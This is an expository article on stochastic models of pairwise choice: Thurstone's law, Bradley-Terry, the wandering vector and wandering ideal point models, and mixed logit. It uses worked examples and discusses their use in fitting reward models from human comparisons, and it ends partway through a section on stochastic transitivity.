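# The wandering vector model and other stochastic models of pairwise choice: why preferences vary from trial to trial and what that means for learning from human comparisons

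## How do standard models explain why people choose differently on different trials?

Stochastic models of pairwise choice give each of two options a probability of being chosen, since people do not choose the same one every time. The field grew out of psychology in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists uses of its methods in wine tasting, journal rankings, chess and the development of large language models. The standard models give every option a stable value and treat variation in people's choices as error around it. The wandering vector model instead lets the importance of the options' attributes shift from trial to trial.

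### Repeated choices and choice probability

*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a typical pairwise comparison experiment, in which a person must choose one of two options on each trial. Thirty participants first stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $3, for each of 60 snacks. Each participant then completed 210 trials, choosing which of two snacks to eat at the end of the session, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice. Participants chose the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of trials.

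Hunger changes during a session, so snacks might be a special case. But people also switch between gambles with stated odds and payoffs, where hunger is a less likely explanation. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked people to choose between the same two lotteries three times. When other questions separated the repetitions, 90% of participants changed their answer on at least one question. When the three repetitions came in a row, and participants knew it, 71% still did. Nearly all the switching happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, participants repeated a choice they had faced when close to indifference and gave the same answer 70.8% of the time. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in this literature.

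Standard models explain the choice probability p(a,b), the probability that a person presented with a and b chooses a. Since the person must choose one of them, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. If the person chooses a in 14 of 20 presentations, an experimenter estimates p(a,b) as 0.7.

A probability of 0.7 can mean that one person chooses a on about 70 occasions out of 100, or that 70 people out of 100 choose a, each of whom would do so every time. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a 1927 paper that much of the later work builds on, the psychologist Louis Thurstone distinguished these as Case I (one observer judges each pair many times) and Case II (each member of a group judges each pair once). Thurstone thought it safe for practical purposes to extend the first case to the second, provided the group was not "split in some curious way". The group version suits surveys, and *An Experimental Study of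 Nationality Preferences* used it. It is also the usual reading in AI training. For example, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the probability as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator, a person whose comparisons serve as training data, prefers one response to another.

When people in a group disagree, their pooled choices can look like those of a group with no preference. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes two judges who tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, with five comparisons per pair of diets for each judge. The first judge chose the meat from diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons. A statistical test on those totals finds no sign that the diets differ, but a test for disagreement between the judges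 does find a difference. The pooled choice probabilities were near one half because the judges had opposite tastes.

### Thurstone's fluctuating values

Thurstone observed that people judge the same pair inconsistently, and concluded that a person's inner response to an option fluctuates. A reader usually sees a certain level of quality in a handwriting specimen, but sometimes it seems a little better or a little worse. Thurstone called the spread of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. On each trial, the person compares their momentary impressions of the two options and picks the one that seems better.

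Let A and B be the momentary values of options a and b. Suppose both follow normal distributions, with means S(a) and S(b), standard deviations σ(a) and σ(b), and correlation ρ. The person chooses a whenever A − B is positive. If A and B are jointly normal, their difference is also normal. Its mean is S(a) − S(b) and its variance is σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b). Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, we get

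p(a,b) = Φ( [S(a) − S(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρσ(a)σ(b)] ).

This is Thurstone's law in its full form, and nobody can fit it as it stands. If every pair may have its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown along with its one observation, so the unknowns always outnumber the data. Thurstone therefore worked through a series of simplifications, the last of which he called Case V. It sets the correlation to zero and gives every option the same dispersion σ. The denominator becomes √2·σ, and with σ as the unit of measurement,

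p(a,b) = Φ( [S(a) − S(b)] / √2 ).

When two options are one unit apart, the probability of choosing the higher one is then 0.76. To find the distance between two options from an observed choice proportion, the experimenter looks up the normal deviate for that proportion and multiplies it by 1.4142.

Thurstone discussed when the assumption of zero correlation might fail. A reader in a generous mood may overrate both specimens at once, which makes the correlation positive. An unusually fine specimen can also make its neighbour look worse, which pushes the correlation in the negative direction. A correlation that is the same for every pair only changes the unit of measurement, and Bradley states Case V in this more general form. Correlations that differ between pairs do more than change the unit. Thurstone also warned that the assumption of equal dispersions "should not be made without experimental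 test".

The model can fit real choices closely. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) applies it to 303 students in Vienna who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. The estimated values are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, in units of the standard deviation of the difference, with Stockholm set at zero. The model's probability of choosing London over Paris is therefore Φ(0.421) = 0.66, which matches the observed share if the undecided students are split equally.

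### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model starts from a simpler formula. Each option has a positive strength π, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths:

p(a,b) = π(a) / [π(a) + π(b)].

Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Most users now work with the score u = log π, which can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π(a) turns it into the logistic function of the score difference:

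p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(a) − u(b)]) = logistic(u(a) − u(b)).

If a has score 1 and b has score 0, then p(a,b) = 1/(1 + e^−1), which is about 0.73.

The model uses one score per option for all of that option's comparisons, so it can predict comparisons that nobody ran. Bradley fits it to a taste test of four versions of a product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the model predicts about 116 wins from their fitted strengths of 0.5193 and 0.1082. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, but the model predicts that version 3 would win about 62% of the time, based on their strengths of 0.2294 and 0.1431. A test against the observed counts gave no reason to doubt the model.

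Bradley-Terry looks like a formula without a psychology, but it follows from Thurstone's picture with a different error distribution. Both belong to the family of random utility models, in which each option's utility is a random variable and the person chooses the option with the highest realised utility. Write that utility as U(a) = u(a) + ε(a), a constant score plus an error. Suppose the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that U(b) falls below some value x is then

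F_b(x) = exp(−e^−[x − u(b)]),

and the density of U(a) at x is

f_a(x) = e^−[x − u(a)] · exp(−e^−[x − u(a)]).

Option a wins if U(a) takes some value x and U(b) falls below it. Adding up over all x gives

p(a,b) = ∫ f_a(x) F_b(x) dx = ∫ e^u(a) · e^−x · exp(−e^−x · [e^u(a) + e^u(b)]) dx.

Now substitute t = e^−x. As x runs from minus infinity to infinity, t runs from infinity down to 0, and the factor e^−x dx becomes −dt. Reversing the limits removes the minus sign:

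p(a,b) = e^u(a) ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · [e^u(a) + e^u(b)]) dt = e^u(a) / [e^u(a) + e^u(b)].

That is the Bradley-Terry formula with π = e^u. Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel variables of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, a basic property given in EPFL lecture notes.

There is a loose psychological reason to expect one error distribution or the other. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who supposed that a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution approaches the normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of them, its distribution approaches the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus, which gives the Bradley-Terry model. Choice data will rarely show which model is right. The table compares the two models with their error variances set equal.

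| Score difference | p(a,b), Bradley-Terry | p(a,b), Case V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The columns never differ by much more than 0.02. Bradley compares choosing between the models to choosing between logits and probits in biological assay, where people usually pick whichever is more convenient.

### What "fixed utility" means

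In Case V and Bradley-Terry, which are random utility models, the score u(a) is the same on every trial. Choices vary because the person's realised utility on each trial is that score plus a fresh error, and the errors have the same distribution whatever the options are. People disagree about what the error represents. Thurstone took it to be a real fluctuation in perception. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009), an econometrics textbook, treats it as the part of utility that the researcher does not know. Others treat it as a mistake by someone with a stable ranking. The choice probabilities are the same under all of these interpretations.

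In all these models, p(a,b) depends on the two options only through u(a) − u(b), so a choice probability near one half can only come from a small score difference. For example, one person might be choosing between two nearly identical chocolate bars, while another is torn between a chocolate bar and an apple. If each splits their choices evenly, the models assign both people a score difference of zero. They also imply that the second person would choose the apple over any third snack exactly as often as they would choose the chocolate bar over it.

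A similarly tight rule applies when scores are further apart. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, so if a beats b with odds of 2 to 1 and b beats c with odds of 3 to 1, then a beats c with odds of 6 to 1. Fixed scores also guarantee stochastic transitivity, a family of weaker conditions on how the choice probabilities among three options relate to each other. These restrictions are strong, but they often hold well enough. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer testing. When it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed judgements of any pair that included such a product.

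### Fitting a reward model

AI developers use the Bradley-Terry model to learn a reward model, which scores a system's outputs to guide its further training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing agents from people's comparisons of short video clips. For language models, annotators typically compare responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss remains the most common objective for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

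The fitting works as follows. For a prompt x, an annotator prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻. A neural network r assigns each response a score, and under Bradley-Terry the probability of the annotator's choice is logistic(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)). The training procedure adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

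loss = −log logistic( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ).

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response one point higher, 0.69 if it scores the two equally, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point lower. When annotators disagree about a pair, some labels push the score difference up and others push it down. Suppose a share q of annotators prefers y to y′, and let d be the score of y minus the score of y′. The average loss has slope logistic(d) − q, so it reaches its minimum where logistic(d) = q. If the network is free to set the scores for that pair, a 73% majority therefore produces a difference of about 1, and an even split produces a difference of zero.

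In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the annotators whose comparisons trained the reward model agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same choice probability p and annotators answered independently, two of them would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 72.6% agreement would correspond to a p of about 0.84. Christiano and colleagues added a second kind of error to the model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the score difference is. With this change, an option's predicted choice probability cannot exceed 0.95.

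In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y), where φ lists the features and η their weights. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fitting this model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The regression estimates a single η and applies it to all trials and annotators. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends the Bradley-Terry model for its simple loss but acknowledges that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

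Comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Adding the same number to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. For example, doubling a difference of 1 raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Modellers choose the constant by convention. Cattelan set Stockholm's score to zero, and the InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that responses written by annotators scored zero on average. A positive score therefore does not mean that people like a response. As Cattelan notes, two people can make the same choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all.

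## How does the wandering vector model turn a random vector into a choice?

The wandering vector model scores each option with a weighted sum of its attributes, as the linear reward model does, but uses new weights on each trial. A person who cares mainly about accuracy in one comparison may care more about tone in the next, and so can choose differently between the same two options.

Psychologists were already representing people's tastes as vectors in 1960. DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg (1987), in *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model*, cite work that Tucker and Slater published that year. In this approach, each product is a point in a space, each consumer is a vector (an arrow from the origin), and the consumer prefers whichever product lies further in the vector's direction. If the vector is fixed, the consumer always ranks the products the same way, so the model can't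 account for inconsistent choices. In a 1980 book chapter, J. Douglas Carroll proposed that the vector fluctuates around a central position. De Soete and Carroll (1983), in *A Maximum Likelihood Method for Fitting the Wandering Vector Model*, showed how to estimate the model from data and extended it to allow for further sources of error and for graded comparisons, in which people report how strongly they prefer the option they choose.

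### Projecting an option onto a vector

In the model an option is a list of coordinates, one for each attribute. Write x = (x₁, …, x_R) for an option with R attributes, and y = (y₁, …, y_R) for the weights that a person gives to those attributes at some moment. The option's utility at that moment is the scalar product of the two lists:

y·x = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_R x_R.

A weight can be negative, which means that the person would currently rather have less of that attribute.

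Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, interpret the scalar product geometrically. The vector y is an arrow from the origin, x is a point, and a perpendicular runs from the point to the line containing the arrow. The projection of x onto y is the distance from the origin to the foot of this perpendicular, counted as negative if the foot is on the opposite side of the origin from the arrow. It equals y·x / ‖y‖, where ‖y‖ = √(y₁² + … + y_R²) is the length of the arrow. Both options in a comparison project onto the same arrow, so their weighted sums are divided by the same length, and the option with the larger sum also has the larger projection.

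The length of the arrow therefore has no effect on the choice. Doubling every weight doubles both utilities, so the same option is still chosen. The choice on a given trial depends only on the arrow's direction, meaning the signs of the weights and their ratios to one another.

### One trial, step by step

For example, a person might compare three chatbot answers that differ in accuracy and warmth. Answer A is accurate and very warm, with coordinates (1, 3). Answer B is a little less accurate and has a neutral tone, with coordinates (0.8, 0). Answer C is the baseline for the other two, with coordinates (0, 0).

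On average, this person gives accuracy a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 0. These averages form the centroid vector, μ = (1, 0). The momentary weights follow a multivariate normal distribution, N(μ, Σ), where the covariance matrix Σ lists the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. In this example, Σ is the identity matrix I, so each weight has a variance of 1 and the two weights vary independently.

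A person whose weight on warmth averages 0 still reacts to warmth on individual trials. The weight is positive on half of the trials, when the person enjoys a friendly tone, and negative on the other half, when the person dislikes it.

A trial begins with a draw of y from N(μ, Σ). The person projects both answers onto y and chooses the one with the larger projection. Here are two draws, with the utilities that they give to the three answers:

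| Weights drawn, y | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, −0.5) | −0.3 | 0.96 | 0 | B |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.56 | 0 | A |

On the first draw, A gains 1.2 for accuracy and loses 1.5 for warmth. The arrow (1.2, −0.5) has length 1.3, so the projections are −0.23 for A and 0.74 for B. On the second draw, the person likes warmth only a little, but A is warm enough that this puts it far ahead. Each draw yields a consistent ranking of all three answers (B, C, A on the first and A, B, C on the second), so the person makes no mistake on either trial.

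On each trial, the person applies the same weights to both options, and this strongly affects the model's predictions. Suppose the person compares A with an answer at (0.9, 3), which is equally warm but slightly less accurate. The weight on warmth changes both utilities by the same amount, so only the weight on accuracy decides the choice. The person picks A whenever that weight is positive, which happens on 84% of trials. If the person instead drew separate weights for each answer, the warmth terms would no longer cancel, and the probability of choosing A would fall to 51%.

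### From the random vector to a choice probability

The person chooses a over b when y·a is larger than y·b, which is the same as saying that y·(a − b) is positive. Write d for the difference a − b. With two attributes,

y·d = y₁d₁ + y₂d₂.

A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so two numbers are enough to describe y·d. Its mean is μ₁d₁ + μ₂d₂, or μ·d. Its variance is

d₁² Var(y₁) + d₂² Var(y₂) + 2d₁d₂ Cov(y₁, y₂),

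which in matrix notation is d'Σd for any number of attributes. (The prime turns a column of numbers into a row.) A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Putting the mean and the standard deviation into this expression gives the model's choice probability:

p(a,b) = Φ( μ·(a − b) / √[(a − b)'Σ(a − b)] ).

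The numerator is the difference between the options' mean utilities, their utilities under the centroid vector. The denominator measures how much that difference varies from trial to trial. When Σ is the identity, the denominator is simply ‖a − b‖, the straight-line distance between the two options. The three answers in the example have mean utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the formula gives:

| Pair | Difference in coordinates | Difference in mean utility | Distance | Ratio | Probability of choosing the first |
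|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (0.2, 3) | 0.2 | 3.01 | 0.067 | 0.527 |
| A and C | (1, 3) | 1 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 0.624 |
| B and C | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.841 |

The person prefers B to C more reliably than A to C, although A has the higher mean utility. B and C differ only in accuracy, which the person nearly always values. A and C also differ by three units of warmth, and the weight on warmth varies so much that the person chooses C over A on many trials.

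This is Thurstone's full law with an explanation of its variances and correlations. The momentary value of option a has mean μ·a and variance a'Σa, and its covariance with the momentary value of b is a'Σb. Inserting these into Thurstone's formula gives the expression above, because a'Σa + b'Σb − 2a'Σb equals (a − b)'Σ(a − b). The correlations, which were separate unknowns in Thurstone's version, follow from the options' coordinates, so options with similar attributes have values that rise and fall together.

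We can also picture the choice probability using the line through the origin perpendicular to a − b. A momentary vector that ends on a's side of this line leads to the choice of a, and one that ends on the other side leads to the choice of b. The cloud of endpoints is centred on μ, and with Σ = I it has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the choice probability depends only on how far μ lies from the line. For A and B, the line runs almost along the accuracy axis and passes 0.067 from μ, so it splits the cloud nearly in half.

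### When Σ can be the identity

Assuming the identity matrix doesn't restrict the model for a single person, as long as every weight varies at least a little. If a person's weight on warmth varies more than their weight on accuracy, we can shrink the warmth weight until the two vary equally and stretch the warmth axis by the same factor, which leaves the person's choices unchanged.

If the person's weight on warmth has a standard deviation of 2 and everything else in the example stays the same, the probability of choosing A over B is Φ(0.2/6.003), or 0.513. Doubling the warmth coordinates and halving the warmth weights moves answer A from (1, 3) to (1, 6) and reduces the standard deviation of the weight on warmth to 1, but leaves every scalar product unchanged. The distance between A and B is then 6.003, so the formula with Σ = I also gives 0.513.

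The same argument works for any invertible covariance matrix, which factors as Σ = LL', where L is a square matrix. Define new weights w = L⁻¹y and new coordinates x* = L'x. Then w·x* = y·x for every option, so all choices stay the same, and the covariance matrix of w is L⁻¹Σ(L⁻¹)' = I. The centroid becomes L⁻¹μ. If the coordinates are inferred from the data, as in Carroll and De Soete's work, choices alone cannot distinguish the two descriptions. A researcher who has measured the attributes in fixed units can still use the identity covariance matrix, but then has to estimate how much to stretch each axis.

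The argument fails for several people who judge the same options, because they must share one set of coordinates. Suppose a second person's weights on accuracy and warmth both have a standard deviation of 1 in the original units. Doubling the warmth coordinates, as the first person requires, reduces the second person's standard deviation on warmth to 0.5. Multiplying all of the second person's weights by 2 doesn't change their choices, since the length of the arrow has no effect, but it raises the standard deviation on accuracy to 2 as it returns the one on warmth to 1. A single stretch works for both people only if their covariance matrices are proportional.

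In what Carroll and De Soete call the standard model, everyone's covariance matrix is the identity, and each person or subgroup has a separate centroid. People can then differ in how much warmth matters to them on average, but not in how much each of their weights varies. The general model gives each person their own covariance matrix as well as a centroid. In the chatbot example, it could describe one annotator whose view of warmth hardly changes and another whose view depends on the time of day.

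### The certainty ceiling

With Σ = I the formula simplifies further. The scalar product μ·d equals ‖μ‖ · ‖d‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the centroid vector and the difference between the options. Dividing by ‖d‖ removes the size of the difference altogether:

p(a,b) = Φ(‖μ‖ cos θ).

The difference between the two options affects the choice probability only through its direction. The cosine of the angle between it and the centroid μ is at most 1, so no choice probability can exceed Φ(‖μ‖). In the example, μ has length 1, so the maximum is about 0.841. The choice between B and C reaches this maximum because B − C points in the same direction as μ. If Σ is not the identity, the same reasoning applies after the change of coordinates, and the maximum is Φ(√(μ'Σ⁻¹μ)).

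The size of an improvement then makes no difference to how reliably people choose it. B is 0.8 units more accurate than C, and the person picks it 84.1% of the time. The person would pick B just as often if it were 0.001 or 100 units more accurate than C, because they choose the less accurate answer only when the momentary weight on accuracy is negative, which happens in 15.9% of draws regardless of the gap.

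Neither part of this prediction is believable. People do not choose a wildly inaccurate answer over an accurate one of the same tone on one trial in six, and they do not notice a tiny advantage as reliably as a huge one. By contrast, under Case V and the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing the better option falls smoothly towards one half as the two options become more alike, and approaches one as the better option's advantage grows.

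A longer centroid raises the ceiling. With two attributes and Σ = I, about 95% of the momentary vectors end inside a circle of radius 2.45 around the centroid. In the example, that circle contains the origin, so the vectors can point in any direction, including directly opposite the centroid. If the centroid were 5 units long, the circle would lie well away from the origin, and nearly all the vectors would point within about 30 degrees of the centroid. The ceiling would then be so close to 1 that the person would almost never reject an improvement along μ.

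But this makes the problem with small differences worse. If a person chooses one option in some pair 99% of the time, the centroid must be at least 2.33 units long. Any improvement in the direction of μ, however small, will then also win at least 99% of the time. With a centroid 2.33 units long, the model produces a choice probability of 0.6 only if the angle between the centroid and the difference between the options is about 84 degrees. The options must therefore involve a trade-off in which, on average, gains on one attribute largely cancel losses on another. Fixed-utility models can explain near-even choices only by near-equal scores, whereas the pure wandering vector model cannot explain them by the options being hard to tell apart.

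### Adding error to each option

De Soete and Carroll's extensions to further sources of error offer a way out. In a simple version, the person still applies one momentary set of weights to both options, but each option's utility also receives an independent error:

U(x) = y·x + e(x).

The error e(x) might come from misreading one of the answers. If each error is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², the difference between the two errors has variance 2τ², and this adds to the variance from the weights:

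p(a,b) = Φ( μ·(a − b) / √[(a − b)'Σ(a − b) + 2τ²] ).

As the options become more similar, the numerator shrinks to zero but 2τ² keeps the denominator above zero, so the probability approaches one half. When the options are far apart, 2τ² is negligible next to the variance from the weights, so the probability is close to its value in the pure model.

The ceiling remains at Φ(‖μ‖) when Σ = I, and the errors lower every probability if nothing else changes. Including them helps because the weights no longer have to account for all the inconsistency. A person who hesitates between similar answers can still have a long centroid, which makes choices between answers that differ more nearly certain. The next table compares three versions of the model for two answers that differ only in accuracy. Each version gives the more accurate answer a probability of 0.841 when the gain in accuracy is 0.8, as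 it is between B and C.

| Gain in accuracy | Wandering weights only | Wandering weights and option errors | Option errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.841 | 0.553 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The version with both sources has a centroid of (3, 0), Σ = I and an error with a standard deviation of 1.6 on each answer, and its choice probability has a ceiling of 0.9987. In the version with option errors only, the weights stay at (1, 0) on every trial, which makes it Thurstone's Case V with utilities that depend on attributes. The extended formula therefore reduces to Case V when Σ is zero and to the pure wandering vector model when τ is zero.

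The errors matter most for options that are close together. With the original centroid of (1, 0), giving each answer an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probability of choosing B over C from 0.841 to 0.773. The probability of choosing A over B falls only from 0.527 to 0.526, because nearly all of the variation in that choice already comes from the unstable weight on warmth.

### The wandering ideal point model

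Vector models have another weakness that option errors don't fix, which is that they treat more of a good thing as always better. Under such a model, if the weight on warmth is positive on some trial, the person prefers a gushing answer to a friendly one, and would prefer an even more gushing one to both. DeSarbo and colleagues call this property unattractive and report Carroll's view that few real-world quantities behave this way, with money, happiness and health as possible exceptions.

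*The wandering ideal point model* (De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, 1986) replaced the random direction with a random point. On each trial the person has in mind an ideal combination of attributes, y, and chooses the option nearer to it. The ideal point has a normal distribution, N(μ, Σ), as the vector did. Ideal points come from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, whose unfolding model gave each person a fixed ideal point.

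The choice probability takes only a few lines to derive. The person chooses a over b if the squared distance from a to y is smaller:

‖a − y‖² < ‖b − y‖².

Expanding both sides gives

‖a‖² − 2y·a + ‖y‖² < ‖b‖² − 2y·b + ‖y‖².

The term ‖y‖² cancels, and rearranging the rest leaves

y·a − ½‖a‖² > y·b − ½‖b‖².

This is the vector model's rule with a penalty of ½‖x‖² on each option. The penalty is not random, so the variance of the difference is the same as before and only the mean changes. Writing u*(x) = μ·x − ½‖x‖², we get

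p(a,b) = Φ( [u*(a) − u*(b)] / √[(a − b)'Σ(a − b)] ).

Suppose the ideal answer in the example has an average position of (1, 0), with Σ = I. The adjusted utilities are −4 for A, 0.48 for B and 0 for C. The probability of choosing A over B falls from 0.527 to 0.068, and A now also loses to C, winning only 10% of the time. B still beats C, with a probability of 0.726. A does worse because it is three units too warm, although its accuracy matches that of the average ideal answer.

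In the picture, the dividing line between two options now runs halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them, so it no longer has to pass through the origin. The choice probability depends on how far the average ideal point lies from the dividing line. Since that distance can be arbitrarily large, the model has no certainty ceiling. But two very similar options still don't give a probability near one half. If one answer is at C's position and the other is slightly more accurate, the person chooses the more accurate one about 84% of the time, as in the vector model.

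With an ideal point, setting Σ to the identity restricts the model, even for a single person. Stretching the warmth axis can change which option is nearest to the ideal point, because shrinking the weights to compensate preserves scalar products but not distances. Carroll and De Soete's standard version still sets Σ to the identity, so it makes a real assumption about the person. That version described students' choices among celebrities better than the vector model did.

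The vector model is a limiting case of the ideal point model. When an ideal point is very far from the options, the circles around it are almost straight lines where they pass through the options, so the nearest option is the one that lies furthest in the ideal point's direction. The penalty ½‖x‖² becomes negligible next to μ·x when the average ideal point is much further from the origin than the options are. If the options keep their coordinates, the spread of the ideal points must grow with their distance. Otherwise, all the momentary ideal points would lie in the same direction and choices would become certain. In the table, the average ideal point moves outwards along the accuracy axis and the standard deviation increases with it.

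| Average ideal point | Standard deviation | p(A,B) | p(A,C) | p(B,C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.726 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 0.464 | 0.563 | 0.831 |
| (100, 0) | 100 | 0.520 | 0.618 | 0.840 |
| Wandering vector model | | 0.527 | 0.624 | 0.841 |

Choices can vary even when the ideal point is fixed. DeSarbo and colleagues proposed a model in which each consumer has a fixed ideal point and an independent error of constant variance is added to the squared distance to each product. The numerator of their formula is twice the difference in u*, but the denominator is the same for every pair, so the choice probability depends only on the difference between two fixed scores, as in Case V. Whether a model avoids the restrictions of fixed utility therefore depends much more on where the randomness enters than on the shape of the utility function.

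### The same algebra in economics

Economists arrived at the wandering vector formula independently and somewhat earlier. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, wanted to predict how commuters travel to the centre of Washington, D.C. According to their 1976 working paper, an earlier version dates from August 1975. In their model, which economists now call a random-coefficients probit, the utility of a way of travelling is a weighted sum of its attributes plus a normal error, and the weights also have a normal distribution. For a choice between two options, this is the wandering vector model with option errors, and the formula for the choice probability is the same, although economists call the weights coefficients and write them as β.

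Random weights served a different purpose here, which was to avoid a limitation of conditional logit, the usual method at the time. Conditional logit extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options by giving each option a share proportional to e^u. The ratio between two options' shares therefore stays the same whatever other options are available, a property called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a bus, and the city adds a second bus service identical to the first. Conditional logit predicts that each option will get a third of the commuters, so many drivers will switch to a bus just like the one they had already rejected. With random weights, the two buses have the same weighted sum for every commuter. If the weights account for nearly all of the variation, the two buses split the existing bus passengers and the drivers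 keep driving.

Wise and Hausman fitted both models to data on the Washington commuters, who had three ways to travel, and found that the predictions differed substantially. Choice probabilities are much harder to compute for three or more options than for two. In a pairwise choice, only one difference has to be positive, so Φ gives the probability directly. With three options, the chosen one must beat both of the others on the same draw of weights, which requires a double integral. Wise and Hausman considered the computation quite feasible for four or five options.

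The economists' weights vary from one commuter to the next, while Carroll's vector varies from one trial to the next. The formula is the same for both, as it is for Thurstone's group and single observer, so we can't tell the two kinds of variation apart if each person makes only one choice.

### Mixed logit

Most economists who want random weights today use mixed logit, which replaces the normal option errors with the Gumbel errors that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Given a particular set of weights β, the probability of choosing a over b is therefore logistic(β·(a − b)). The overall probability is the average over all the weights that might apply:

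p(a,b) = ∫ logistic(β·(a − b)) dG(β),

where G is the distribution of the weights. If G puts all its probability on one set of weights, the average has a single term and the model reduces to the linear reward model. Otherwise the integral usually has no closed form, and researchers approximate it by drawing many values of β and averaging the resulting logistic probabilities.

The extra computation allows G to be almost any distribution. *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) mentions normal and log-normal weights, and also distributions with a finite number of values, which divide the population into classes that each have their own weights. The log-normal is useful for attributes such as accuracy because it takes only positive values, so a person never wants a less accurate answer for its own sake. Without negative weights, the certainty ceiling disappears for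 answers that differ only in accuracy, and people choose the more accurate answer practically every time if the difference is large enough.

McFadden and Train proved that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as desired. Their result guarantees that suitable variables and a suitable G exist, but doesn't show how to find them or keep them simple.

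The pure wandering vector model has no option error, so mixed logit matches it only in the limit of infinitely large weights. If the weights follow the example's distribution, N((1, 0), I), mixed logit gives a probability of 0.669 for choosing B over C, well below the wandering vector model's 0.841, because the Gumbel errors add noise. Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes those errors relatively small and raises the probability to 0.835. As the multiplier grows without bound, the logistic function approaches a step from 0 to 1 at β·(a − b) = 0, and its average over the weights approaches the probability that β·(a − b) is positive. McFadden and Train point out that if choices really came from random weights with no other error, the multiplier estimated in fitting would keep growing. They consider this rarely a practical problem, since any real specification leaves out something that affects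 choices, and the omitted influences behave like option errors.

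## Which patterns of choice can a wandering vector produce that fixed utilities cannot?

In the chatbot example, answer A has a higher mean utility than answer B, yet the person chooses B over C on 84.1% of trials and A over C on only 62.4%. Fixed utilities cannot produce this pattern because they guarantee stochastic transitivity. If A's fixed utility were at least as high as B's, the person would choose A over C at least as often as B over C.

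### Three grades of transitivity

Someone with transitive preferences who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. When choices vary, transitivity has to be defined by probabilities, and it comes in three strengths. Suppose a person chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least 1/2.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least the smaller of p(a,b) and p(b,c).
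- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two.

If p(a,b) is 0.6 and p(b,c) is 0.8, p(a,c) must be at least 0.5 under the weak condition, 0.6 under the moderate one and 0.8 under the strong one.

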